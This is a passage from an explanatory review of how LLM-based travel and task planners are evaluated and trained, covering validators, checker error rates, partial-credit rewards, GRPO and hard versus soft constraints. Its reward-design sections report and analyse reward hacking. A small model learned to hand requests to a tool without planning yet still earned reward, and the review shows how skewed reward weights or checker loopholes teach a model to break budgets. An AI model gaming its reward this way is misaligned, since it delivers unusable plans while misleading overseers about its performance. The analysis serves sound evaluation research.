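In the first row, every accepted problem differed from its reference. A difference is not always an error, because the strict comparison requires both versions to have the same objects, starting facts, goals and quantity to optimise, apart from the names of objects. The Planetarium row is better evidence because a second test there, which compares the meaning of the problems, gave the same overall match rate as the strict comparison, 41.7%. The 20% were therefore probably real mistakes rather than different ways to write the same problem. Runs with the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same broad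 pattern.

In all these cases, VAL correctly found that the plans were valid for the problems the language model had written. The same would happen to the couple if a model recorded their limit as $15,000, the planner stayed within that figure, and the validator checked the plan against it.

### Who checks the checker?

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who plans with a language model should add an independent, sound validator. A validator is sound if it never accepts a plan that breaks the stated rules. They want it kept separate from the planning code because checks written for one task can leave out basic rules. These checks may confirm that a plan reaches its goal but not that each action is allowed. For example, a checker for a number puzzle might accept any expression that equals 24, even if it uses one of the given numbers twice.

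They also advise against using language models as judges of plans. The evidence from Rosa and colleagues supports this, though it is limited. They read 24 of their system's outputs themselves and compared their own verdicts with the critic's:

| | Faithful to the description | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Critic rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic was right in 13 cases out of 24, and a coin toss would be right in 12 on average. The sample is small, and the critic was GPT-4.1 mini, which is far from the strongest model. The result still shows that a judge can both pass bad work and reject good work, so its total number of acceptances is a poor measure of either error.

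Katz and colleagues answer the usual objection to strict validation, that real requests are too open-ended for it, by saying that researchers should define a version of the task in which correctness can be checked. This works for the couple's budget and train times, though probably not for a wish to have "a relaxing trip". Even in a fully formal problem, some claims are much harder to check than others. A program can quickly test whether a sequence of actions is valid, but to confirm that it is the cheapest one, the program has to rule out every cheaper plan, which can be as hard as planning itself.

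Soundness also doesn't protect against wrong reference answers. In a planning problem about watching a film, the action "get-pop" meant getting a soda. Katz and colleagues found that an earlier version of the AutoPlanBench benchmark had described it in ordinary language as "get population of an object".

Reference plans can also hide a checker's faults if they had to pass that checker to be included. The students' plans for TravelPlanner all had to pass the evaluation script, so rerunning it on them can't show whether it raises false alarms. Xie and colleagues also reviewed every request and plan themselves, and only this kind of review is independent of the code.

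### How to test a checker

The most direct test is to give the checker plans with known faults. The evaluator starts with a plan that a person has confirmed is feasible and changes one thing at a time. The cheaper version of the couple's trip is a good starting plan because it passes all ten checks and costs exactly the $1,500 limit.

| Test plan | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The $1,500 trip, unchanged | No errors |
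| One admission costs $1 more | Only the budget check fails, by $1 |
| The items add up to $1,720, but the plan gives a total of $1,450 | The budget check fails, by $220 |
| An invented hotel replaces the real one | The hotel does not exist, and the budget check returns "cannot tell" |
| The hotel price is in words | The right total or a recorded error, but never a price of $0 |
| Two museums are closed, one of them on the last day | The opening-hours check reports both |
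| One restaurant appears twice under slightly different names | The repeated-restaurant check fails |
| A blank page | The plan fails, and no check passes by default |

Changing one thing at a time in a test plan shows which checker is responsible for a wrong result. The evaluator should then put several faults in the same plan, because one can hide another. For example, a plan with an invented hotel and overpriced meals would show whether the budget checker still flags the meals.

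The tests should also begin with the plan in prose, so that they cover the parser. To test whether requests are translated correctly, the evaluator can keep the same plan and change the request. If the couple lower their limit from $1,500 to $1,400, the same trip should fail. If it still passes, the checker did not receive the new limit.

With enough test plans, the evaluator can calculate two error rates for each constraint:

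```
miss rate         = violating plans that the checker passes / all violating plans

false-alarm rate  = compliant plans that the checker fails / all compliant plans
```

The critic in Rosa and colleagues' sample missed three of seven unfaithful problems (43%) and raised false alarms on eight of 17 faithful ones (47%). With only seven unfaithful cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 75%, even if they were a random sample. A larger test narrows the range. If a checker catches all of 100 planted violations, its true miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 3%.

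Reducing false alarms often increases missed violations, and vice versa. *HiMAP-Travel* checks whether a plan books the same place twice under slightly different names by measuring how similar the names are and treating them as one place above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the check blocked eight valid bookings at places with similar names. At 1.00, which requires identical names, it missed 12 real duplicates. The researchers chose 0.95, which caught 99.1% of duplicates, and 98.3% of the bookings it flagged were duplicates. The right threshold might be different for a benchmark that uses the check to disqualify plans than for a travel agent who only wants a warning.

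How far to trust a clean report also depends on how often the plans break the constraint. Let *b* be the share of plans that break it, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Among plans with a clean report, the share that break the constraint is

```
        b × m
-------------------------
b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f)
```

For a checker with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this gives:

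| Plans that break the constraint | Clean reports that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 31.5% |

The same checker is reliable for a strong planner and unreliable for a weak one. This matters when a system keeps generating plans until one passes, a common way to make up for a weak planner. Katz and colleagues note that valid plans may be so rare that such a system needs an enormous number of attempts. The formula also implies that if 90% of the drafts are over budget, almost a third of the plans that pass will be too, however many attempts the system makes.

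These figures assume that misses are random, but in practice a checker tends to miss the same kind of plan every time. TravelPlanner's budget code, for example, misses invented hotels when it runs alone. Planted violations can reveal such a gap only if someone thinks to plant the right kind, so evaluators still need to read some real plans that passed. A second checker written by someone else can help them choose which plans to read, since at least one checker is wrong whenever the two disagree. But if both use the same faulty record, they will give the same wrong answer.

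## Why is partial credit kept, and what happens when models are optimised against it?

Researchers keep partial credit, even though it can hide failures, mostly because the share of plans that pass every check is often close to zero. When all the scores are near zero, reporting only that share doesn't help researchers compare systems or improve them.

### What a pass rate leaves out

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran three sizes of the same language model on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests, before and after training them for the task. The last column gives a range because it covers four training rewards.

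| Model size (parameters) | Commonsense checks passed, untrained | Plans that pass everything, untrained | Plans that pass everything, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.1% | 0.0% | 30.1–34.9% |
| 3 billion | 46.5% | 0.0% | 46.6–49.9% |
| 7 billion | 55.8% | 0.1% | 57.0–62.8% |

The untrained models have nearly the same pass rate, but they differ in the share of commonsense checks they pass, and they kept that order after training. Three models are too few to show that partial credit always predicts which system will improve most, but here it was informative when the pass rate was not.

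Partial scores can also rank models in the wrong order. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o passed more of both TravelPlanner's commonsense checks and its user-requirement checks than DeepSeek-R1, but only 14 of GPT-4o's 180 plans passed everything, against 22 for DeepSeek-R1. A difference of eight plans could be chance, but the higher partial scores didn't guarantee more usable plans.

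Developers can also use scores for single components to see what to fix. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, tracked the most common failures of two models during training. After 800 training steps, the smaller model still often invented places and went over budget, while its other failures had each dropped below 10%. The larger model invented far fewer places, but after 600 steps it still had trouble with costs and hotel rules such as minimum stays. The pass rate would have shown that both models were improving, but not that they needed different fixes.

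Graded scores can also need fewer tasks to detect a difference between two systems. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs roughly this many tasks:

```
n = 7.84 × (variance of system A + variance of system B)
         / (difference between their means)²
```

Suppose that system A passes 1% of tasks and system B passes 2%. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so the two variances add up to about 0.03, and telling the systems apart takes about 2,300 tasks each. If their mean composite scores are 0.60 and 0.65, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 250 tasks each are enough. TravelPlanner's test set, with 1,000 tasks, is too small for the first comparison and more than large enough for the second. Needing fewer tasks is only useful if the composite difference comes from checks that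 matter. If system B scores higher just because it repeats fewer restaurants, the evaluator still won't know which system writes more feasible plans.

### How far from valid is an invalid plan?

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, object that a success rate treats a plan that breaks a rule at its first action the same as one that runs correctly until its last. They gave language models formal planning problems and used the plan validator VAL to find where each plan broke down. On average, only 3.55 actions of a plan could run, while the best possible plans averaged 9.47 actions. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first action. This suggests that the models were not keeping track of the situation even at the start, rather than losing track late in a long plan.

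Armony and colleagues also measure how closely a plan resembles a correct one, but this measure can give credit to a plan that fails at its first step. In one of their examples, Gemma 4 26B's plan for a three-block puzzle got a similarity score of 1.87, when a perfect match with the four-step reference plan would have scored 4. The first action told the arm to pick up a block from the table, but the block wasn't on the table, so none of the plan could run.

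An older way to grade failed plans, included in the 2023 set of planning tests PlanBench, is to check them under relaxed rules. An evaluator can ignore preconditions, so that the arm may lift a block with another block on top of it. It can also ignore whatever an action makes false, so that a block still counts as being on the table after the arm has lifted it. A plan that reaches its goal only under relaxed rules contains the right kinds of steps but breaks a rule on the way. A plan that fails even with both relaxations is missing a step that the goal requires. Neither plan is usable, but the second is further from being valid.

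*Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives credit more strictly. It scores each plan by the share of goal conditions that hold when the plan reaches its first illegal action, so later steps earn nothing. It reports this "goal progress" only as a supplement to VAL's verdict.

### Why training stalls when every plan earns zero

Partial credit matters even more in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts with higher rewards. Many recent travel planners use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model writes a group of plans, often eight, and the software compares each plan with the rest of its group:

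```
advantage of a plan = (its reward − mean reward of the group)
                      / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

A positive advantage makes the plan more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight plans score zero, or all eight get full marks, no plan's score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from that request.

If a model passes with probability *p* on every request, the chance that a group of eight contains no passing plan is (1 − *p*)^8:

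| Plans that pass | Groups of eight with no passing plan |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 2.2% | 84% |
| 6.9% | 56% |
| 19.7% | 17% |

The first row shows the pass rate of Wu and colleagues' untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and the last row shows its pass rate after it learned to imitate a stronger model's successful plans. The imitation stage therefore made the model much easier to train with a pass-or-fail reward.

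A composite reward can provide a training signal even when every plan in a group fails. Suppose the model writes four infeasible plans for the couple's train trip, and they score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Only the last plan, which has the fewest faults, scores above the mean of 0.65, so training favours it.

However, this doesn't help with a constraint that every plan in the group breaks. If all four plans are over budget and the budget check is pass or fail, each loses the same number of points. The group's mean falls by the same amount, so the loss cancels out of every advantage. The model may learn to stop sending people to closed museums, but it learns nothing about the budget until at least one plan stays within it.

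Two experiments with Qwen3-8B show how much the model's initial performance matters for training. Zhu and colleagues had it search for travel information with tools, and at first it delivered no finished plans. When they rewarded only plans that passed every check, all five training runs collapsed. Qi and colleagues gave the model the information it needed. Its pass rate started at 2.2%, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for valid plans raised it to 45.0%.

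*TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for training agents, recommends a pure pass-or-fail reward only if the untrained model succeeds about 40% to 60% of the time. Qi and colleagues' result suggests that a much lower rate can be enough, at least when the model doesn't have to find the information itself.

They then added a reward that doesn't depend on passing any checks. It compares how likely the model is to write a given plan with and without the constraints in the request, and is larger when the constraints make a larger difference. The pass rate rose from 45.0% to 56.1%, and the share of plans that met all user requirements from 48.9% to 59.4%. The reward for valid plans is still necessary because the added reward measures only whether the constraints influence the plan, so a model that reliably did the opposite of what the user asked could also receive a high reward.

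### When the reward favours a violation

Suppose a training reward has the same flaw as the score in the earlier hotel example, adding 0.20 for a better hotel but subtracting only 0.10 for going over budget. An affordable trip earns 0.70, and the same trip with the better hotel earns 0.80 despite going over budget.

This flaw affects an evaluation only when a model happens to overspend, but in training it teaches the model to overspend. If a group contains four affordable trips and four expensive ones, with a mean score of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the expensive trips get an advantage of +1 and the affordable ones −1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same if the expensive trips scored only 0.01 higher than the affordable ones. Even a slight error in the weights can therefore push the model strongly towards violations.

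A deduction of 0.25 would reverse the preference if the budget checker catches every violation. If it misses 30% of them, the average deduction falls to 0.175, less than the 0.20 that the hotel adds, so overspending again raises the average score. Training can make the problem worse if it shifts the model toward violations that the checker misses.

Designers sometimes deliberately rank a bad result above a good one. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), which trains a model to reason about driving with software tools, rewards a wrong answer that used a tool correctly more than a right answer that used none. It does this because the model must first learn that the tools work, and if only correct answers are rewarded, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer. This may help early in training, but the reward keeps ranking those wrong answers above right answers that used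 no tool unless the designers change it.

### Dense, staged and pass-only rewards

Zhu and colleagues trained their travel planners with a reward that avoids the hotel problem because it contains no separate measure of quality. A plan in the wrong format gets nothing. Any other plan gets the sum of five terms, each worth up to one point:

- the share of commonsense checks it passes
- the share of user requirements it meets
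- a point for passing every commonsense check
- a point for meeting every user requirement
- a point for passing everything

They compared this "dense" reward with one using only the last three terms, one using only the last term, and a staged version that moves from dense to pass-only during training. Wu and colleagues later tested nearly the same four designs on models already trained by imitation. The table shows the percentage of TravelPlanner test plans that passed everything.

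| Reward | Zhu and colleagues, 8B | Zhu and colleagues, 32B | Wu and colleagues, 1.5B | Wu and colleagues, 3B | Wu and colleagues, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 39.9 | 42.3 | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Whole categories and pass | 13.3 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Pass only | 0.0 | 44.3 | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Dense, then sparser | 27.1 | 47.0 | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Only Zhu and colleagues' 8B model depended heavily on partial credit. Differences among their 32B results were not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues conclude that pass-only rewards are never the best choice. That is true in their table, but the margins are only one to three points. They tested on 1,000 tasks, so sampling error alone could explain a gap of less than about four points. Dense rewards seem to matter most when a model starts with almost no successes.

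A dense reward can also raise partial scores without producing many more usable plans. Wu and colleagues' 3B model passed 97.6% of commonsense checks after dense training and 90.6% after pass-only training, but the share of its plans that passed every check was almost the same, at 47.0% and 46.6%.

Zhu and colleagues say that all their rewards have the same optimal policy, meaning that the best possible model would behave the same way under each. This holds because every request has a solution, and a perfect plan gets the maximum score whichever terms the reward includes. But real models are imperfect, and the rewards can rank them differently. Suppose a request has five user requirements, and one model always meets everything except the budget. It scores 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8 points per plan. Another model writes a perfect plan half the time and an unreadable one otherwise, averaging 2.5. The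 first model scores higher under the dense reward even though it never succeeds, while the second scores higher under the pass-only reward.

Neither set of experiments shows the dense reward increasing violations overall. After dense training, the share of commonsense checks that Zhu and colleagues' 32B model passed rose from 27.5% to 95.2%, and the share of user-requirement checks rose from 11.4% to 74.2%. Part of that rise came from finishing more plans, since the model had delivered only 41.9% of them before training.

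### TripScore

A reward that also covers quality needs some way to stop quality from making up for a violation. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, built one for a travel company's planning service. It scores a plan in this order:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Breaks a format rule, for example by naming a hotel that isn't in the data supplied | −3 |
| Passes the format rules but breaks a commonsense rule, such as opening hours | 0 |
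| Passes both | 2, plus points for quality and preferences |

An infeasible plan can therefore earn a kind of partial credit, because it gets three more points if it passes the format rules, but it can never score as high as a feasible plan. Two plans that fail at the same stage get the same score, so a plan whose only fault is a visit to a closed museum scores no higher than one with six commonsense faults.

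Qu and colleagues chose the quality weights by asking 203 travel experts to compare pairs of plans in which both had passed the two gates. The experts were therefore choosing between usable trips and never had to decide how much quality would make up for a missing hotel. The resulting score agreed with the experts' majority choice about 60% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

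They then trained Qwen3-14B, first to imitate GPT-5.4's feasible plans and then with reinforcement learning that used the score as the reward. The next table shows the share of plans that passed both gates, calculated by multiplying the two published pass rates. "Structured" requests have preferences chosen from a list, and "free-form" requests are in the users' own words.

| Model | Structured: mean score | Structured: passed both gates | Free-form: mean score | Free-form: passed both gates |
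|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | −0.72 | 35% | −0.24 | 35% |
| After imitation | 1.70 | 77% | 1.89 | 65% |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.87 | 80% | 2.20 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.69 | 76% | 1.81 | 70% |

The score and the share of plans that passed both gates rose together, so there is no sign that the model gained points by breaking the gates' rules. Most of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added only three to six percentage points in a single training run, so its contribution is uncertain.

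These results don't show whether the model stays within spending limits, because the gates don't check the budget. In structured requests, the budget is a preference such as "cost-effective" or "high-end", which the checker compares with the hotel's star rating. Under the published weights, a perfect match earns 0.03 points out of a maximum of 3.1. The reward never adds up what the trip costs. For free-form requests, a language model judges how well the plan fits the request, including the budget. The couple's $1,720 trip would lose points there, but it would still get at least 2 if it passed the gates.

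This design suits many of the company's customers, since 39.3% of users in its logs gave only a destination and a length of stay. The design would not suit a customer with only $1,500 to spend, and training on the score would do little to fix that. Qu and colleagues also left language-model judgments out of the training reward so that the planner couldn't learn to exploit the judge. As a result, requirements that only the judge could check had no direct effect on training.

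Other travel-planning rewards give weaker protection against constraint violations. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) gates its reward only on format and then adds the commonsense and preference scores, so a plan can offset a commonsense failure by better matching the user's preferences.

### Measured cases of optimisation going wrong

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on TravelPlanner's original scoring. The reward rose steadily, but when they read the outputs, they found that the model had settled on one type of response for every request. It restated the request in a sentence, passed that sentence to a planning tool and ended the session.

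In one case, the user wanted a seven-day trip to three Wisconsin cities for $5,700. The model asked the tool to craft an itinerary with flights, hotels and "budget adherence" without having looked up any flights or prices. The response still earned points for satisfying some basic constraints, and points for these "easy" constraints made up almost the whole reward.

The order of the checks contributed to this. TravelPlanner tests the hard constraints last, so a model still failing one easy constraint gained nothing by improving on a hard one. Penaloza and colleagues changed the reward so that a plan is scored on a hard constraint once it meets the easy constraint on which the hard one depends. For example, once the plan includes a real restaurant, the software checks whether the food suits the user.

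*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) trained a planner to choose among 8,640 courses of action for simulated air missions. In two of the five scenarios, the version trained without constraints reached its rewards only after a period of frequent violations. In three runs, the violation rate over 200 missions peaked at 65% to 71%, then fell to between 12% and 18%. One run still broke a constraint in 29.8% of its last 1,000 missions across all scenarios. Someone watching only the reward could have missed both the surge and the remaining violations.

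These missions are very different from travel planning, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to it. But the results show that violations can rise and fall during training, so measuring them only at the end may miss earlier changes.

### Detailed feedback without training

A system can also return the checkers' error messages to the model and ask for another draft, which can improve the plan without changing the model. LLM-Modulo works this way. *ChinaTravel* tested it with an exact verifier that returned each plan's errors for up to ten rounds, which gave the model much more information than any score could.

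Even so, only 7.0% of its plans with GPT-4o passed everything on the easy requests. The error messages were accurate and the model had up to ten chances to use them, so a lack of information can't have been the main obstacle. A model also has to fix one fault without causing another.

Stronger models can make better use of such feedback. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to three rounds of feedback from their rule-based checkers. On free-form requests, the share of plans that passed both gates rose from 70% to 82%, but the average time per plan rose from 28 to 107 seconds. Their benchmark supplies the travel information in advance and has fewer rules, so the newer model isn't the only reason their result differs from *ChinaTravel*'s.

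### A graded signal for training and a strict measure for reporting

Many researchers train on partial credit but report the share of plans that pass every check. Zhu and colleagues, for example, gave their models points for each check passed but used the final pass rate as their main result. This is sensible because the training signal has to distinguish between bad plans, while the published result has to show how many plans are good.

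The strict measure can show that a model has learned the wrong thing from its reward, but it can't correct the model. If the reward adds 0.20 for a better hotel and deducts 0.10 for overspending, the model can gain reward by going over budget, and researchers may discover the low pass rate only after an expensive training run. They can catch the problem earlier by measuring the strict pass rate, and the violation rate for each hard constraint, at regular points during training. They can then keep the version of the model that produces the most feasible plans, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

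When the same checkers determine both the training reward and the reported pass rate, a model can raise both by learning to use a loophole, such as TravelPlanner's failure to detect one restaurant under two names. The final test therefore needs some checks that were not part of the training reward.

A strict measure also has to rule out the right violations and cover the right tasks. *TRIP-Bench* (2026) reports a strict overall result, which allows no violations, and a loose one, which allows up to two violations of sound planning and one of a user constraint, but none of basic feasibility. If the violated user constraint is a spending limit, the couple's trip could pass the loose test. *TREK* (2026) reports the share of perfect results separately for 533 tasks that have a solution and 267 that don't. Models recognise almost all the impossible tasks, so a combined figure would make them look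 better at planning than they are.

Training on detailed partial credit may also reduce performance outside the task. Wu and colleagues tested their 7B models on seven sets of general knowledge questions. The average score was 41.9% before reinforcement learning and 36.7% after training with the dense reward. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to TravelPlanner. But more detailed partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because the pass-only reward also lowered the average, to 38.7%, while the reward for whole categories raised it slightly, to 42.9%.

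The compromise works best when breaking a hard constraint can't raise a plan's total score. If quality points can outweigh a violation, training can reward violations, and strict reporting will at best reveal the damage afterwards.

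## Which requirements should a rubric treat as hard?

Before any plan gets a score, someone has to decide which failures make a plan unacceptable, because no scoring rule can enforce a hard constraint that the evaluator has listed as a preference.

### Where hard constraints come from

Some constraints are physical. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents about how they plan trips. One agent described clients who want to see the Maldives in only four days, though the flights would use up much of that time. The clients didn't know this, so a rubric based only on their request would have left out the flight time.

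Other hard requirements come from law, safety or a service provider's rules. A hotel that bans pets can turn away a couple with a dog, even if the couple is happy with the plan. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which describes software for putting system updates in order, uses safety to separate hard requirements from soft ones. Applying two updates in a less convenient order doesn't endanger the system, so it counts against the plan but doesn't rule it out.

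The user's own words are a third source, as with the couple's $1,500. The fourth is an expert's judgment. Lee and colleagues asked six professionals to plan a task from their own work, and the professionals' strict rules included starting no work before the permits arrive and painting a bathroom's walls before installing the toilet. They found it hard to list all their rules because they usually follow them without thinking. An evaluator may learn more by showing an expert some flawed plans and asking what is wrong with them.

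A plan can also create its own constraints. Sun and colleagues point out that once a traveller books a flight, everything else has to fit around it.

### Two questions to ask

The source of a constraint doesn't settle whether it is hard. Someone could paint around an installed toilet, for instance, though it would take longer. Two questions help:

1. Would the person reject the plan for this failure alone?
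2. Could any improvement elsewhere change their mind?

A constraint is hard if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no. The second question is close to Bouyssou's test for a veto, and it helps the evaluator notice when people use "must" loosely. Suppose the couple say they must not leave before 8 a.m. The evaluator asks whether they would take a 7:30 train if it made the trip $300 cheaper. If they would, the rule is a strong preference.

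Whoever can stop the plan over a requirement should decide whether that requirement is hard. This would be the couple for their own budget and the hotel for a ban on pets.

Evaluators should also judge the plan exactly as written. Otherwise almost any failure would look soft, because travelers could fix an over-budget plan by booking a cheaper hotel, or skip a museum that is closed. Under this rule, a planned visit to even one closed museum is a hard failure, since nobody can carry out that step. An evaluator who finds this too strict can apply the rule only to museums that the user asked to visit.

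The evaluator should ask about small failures as well as large ones. If the couple would accept a total of $1,510, their real limit is higher than $1,500, and the checker should use that higher limit. Many requirements combine a hard limit with a soft preference. For example, the couple can't spend more than $1,500, but they would also like to spend less.

People can't always say in advance which requirements are hard. One mother in Sun and colleagues' study wanted restaurants suitable for children. She realised that noise would rule a restaurant out only when she read a review calling one of them the noisiest the reviewer had ever visited. Asking people about a concrete plan is therefore likely to get better answers than giving them a blank form.

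### The same rule under different labels

Published benchmarks label similar rules differently. In TravelPlanner, a "hard" constraint is one that the user asked for, and many feasibility rules are "commonsense". VeriTrip drops this division because Xu and colleagues argue that a qualified plan should satisfy all 14 constraints on their list at once. They score five kinds of user preference separately.

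| Rule | TravelPlanner | VeriTrip | Answer to the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the budget | "Hard" | Required, with a 10% tolerance | Hard if the user has no more money |
| Repeat no restaurant | "Commonsense" | Required, except at breakfast | Soft for most travellers |
| Serve the food the user asked for | "Hard" | Preference | Soft for a taste, hard for a religious diet |
| Book the type of room the user asked for | "Hard" | Preference | Usually soft |
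| Use the transport the user asked for | "Hard" | Preference | Soft for a dislike of flying, hard for someone who cannot fly |

A VeriTrip plan can therefore meet every required constraint while leaving out an attraction the user called a must-see, but it fails if it sends the user to the same restaurant for two dinners. Neither benchmark's label reliably matches what a particular traveller would reject.

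Whether a plan passes also depends on the budget tolerance. The couple's $1,720 trip fails with a 10% tolerance, which sets their limit at $1,650. It passes with the tolerance in Xu and colleagues' sample code, which allows one and a half times the budget, or $2,250.

TravelPlanner's labels have also changed meaning as other researchers used them. Xie and colleagues justify the rule against repeated attractions by calling such visits "not typical", which is a weak reason to reject a plan. Yet a plan must pass every check to count towards their final pass rate, and they call the plans that pass feasible. *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning* (2024) then describes commonsense constraints as things travellers are not required to do but naturally will. This description fits varying the attractions, but not meeting a hotel's minimum stay, which is in the same group.

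Choi and colleagues describe hard constraints as strict rules taken directly from the user's request. When they adapted the benchmark to live web search, they left out room types and house rules because search results often lack that information. Leaving them out made the comparison between systems fairer, but a traveller with a dog would still need a hotel that accepts it.

If a rubric treats every requirement as hard, a low pass rate is difficult to interpret. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, passed 73.5% of the constraint checks, but only 1.4% of its plans passed them all. These two figures don't show how many of the failed plans were unusable and how many merely repeated a restaurant or scheduled too few activities.

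### Ranking constraints by priority

*Flex-TravelPlanner* gives constraints two levels of priority. The budget is a hard constraint, and the user adds preferences, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant a given number of times, with "if possible".

The researchers wrote 134 requests in which the preference conflicts with the budget. For each request, they calculated the lowest cost of a trip that met the preference and the user's other requirements, then set the budget below that cost. The right response is to give up the preference. The next table shows what two older models did after receiving the preference in a second message.

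| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Met the preference but broke the budget | 59.0% | 61.9% |
| Kept to the budget but missed the preference | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Met both or missed both | 30.6% | 32.8% |

Both models usually made the wrong choice. The preference was always stated second, so they may have been favouring the latest instruction rather than misunderstanding "if possible".

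The benchmark's general measure, the constraint-level pass rate, could not have shown this. A plan that keeps to the budget but misses the preference passes one check out of two, and so does a plan that meets the preference but exceeds the budget, so the researchers had to count the two cases separately.

### How formal languages mark the difference

Planning languages make the author of a problem state which requirements are hard. In PDDL3, the goals of the couple's trip could look like this:

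```
(:goal (and (back-home)
            (<= (total-cost) 1500)
            (preference variety (not (repeated-restaurant)))
            (preference local   (ate-local-speciality))))

(:metric minimize (+ (* 3 (is-violated variety))
                     (* 2 (is-violated local))))
```

The first two goals are hard. The other two, which begin with "preference", are soft, and the last two lines set a penalty of 3 for a repeated restaurant and 2 for missing the local speciality. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) explains that PDDL3 can also put strong and soft constraints on the whole course of a plan. For example, a constraint could require that the couple never run out of money.

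*Evaluating the quality of tourist agendas customized to different travel styles* (2017) treats opening hours and the tourist's available time as restrictions on a sightseeing schedule, and the activities the tourist would like as soft goals. TravelPlanner uses nearly the opposite labels.

In *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching*, the planning software must apply a penalty before it can extend a plan that has broken a preference, and it cannot extend a plan that has broken a hard constraint at all. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) shows that the same idea works in general. A problem with soft goals can be rewritten as one with only hard goals and action costs, and the best plans for the two problems correspond.

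Weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard form for logic problems, also separates hard requirements from soft ones. Each requirement is a clause, a statement that is true or false once every choice has been made. A solver must make all the hard clauses true. Each soft clause has a weight, and the solver looks for the solution with the smallest total weight of broken soft clauses.

Suppose the couple can choose the better hotel (H) for $480 or the cheaper one for $260, and restaurant meals (R) for $390 or picnics for $170. Their other costs stay the same.

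```
hard:            not H, or not R     (both together cost $1,720)
soft, weight 3:  H
soft, weight 2:  R
```

| Hotel | Meals | Total cost | Weight of broken soft clauses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Restaurants | $1,720 | 0 | Not allowed |
| Better | Picnics | $1,500 | 2 | **Best** |
| Cheaper | Restaurants | $1,500 | 3 | Allowed |
| Cheaper | Picnics | $1,280 | 5 | Allowed |

If the budget clause were soft with a weight of 1, the solver would return the $1,720 trip, because the penalty for breaking that clause would be smaller than the penalty for giving up either comfort. A weight of 6 would restore the right answer here, but the clause would still be soft. If the couple had only $1,200, every combination would be too expensive, and the solver would return a trip they can't afford instead of reporting that no solution exists, as it would with a hard budget.

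### Letting users choose the label

Most people will never write PDDL, but Lee and colleagues' system, U-Define, lets users type each rule in ordinary language and mark it as hard or soft. An earlier version had a strictness slider, but users struggled to choose a number or predict its effect.

A language model translates each hard rule into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "A always comes before B". The system translates the result back into plain language for the user to confirm. Another model then writes three plans, and a model checker tests them against the hard rules. A language model rates each plan from one to five stars on how well it meets the soft rules. The system lists the plans by how many hard rules they break, fewest first.

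Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who each planned a family holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Everyone used four versions in random order: the full system, one with only soft rules, one with only hard rules, and one with neither.

| The full system compared with | Users' ratings | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of rule | Better performance, more useful, more satisfying | Fewer |
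| Hard rules only | More useful, more satisfying | More |
| Soft rules only | No significant difference | Fewer |

The differences in the table are statistically significant unless noted otherwise. The third row is the weakest support for the system, because adding hard rules to soft ones did not measurably raise anyone's ratings. However, 12 people are too few to rule out a benefit. The ratings also measure how useful the plans seemed, not how many were feasible.

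In the interviews, nine of the 12 users entered their hard rules first and adjusted the details with soft ones. Five also moved a preference to the hard list after a plan failed to satisfy it. These five had come to use the "hard" label to get the system to follow a preference, so a rubric copied from their lists would contain preferences they would have been willing to give up.

One user saw a plan that had five stars for its soft rules but broke several hard ones, and asked, "how could it be five stars if it didn't do everything". The screen showed both results, but the stars looked like a rating of the whole plan.

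The six professionals used the system differently, relying mostly on hard rules such as regulations, deadlines and budgets, and often leaving the soft list empty. Many of their rules did not fit the system's logic, which handles the order of events but not sums, so it could not properly verify a limit such as $3,500. Translation errors also removed part of the rule in four of the 36 rules checked from the first study. For example, one user wanted the cook to get a snack during the cooking, but the translated rule accepted a snack at any time.

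### When the rubric doesn't say

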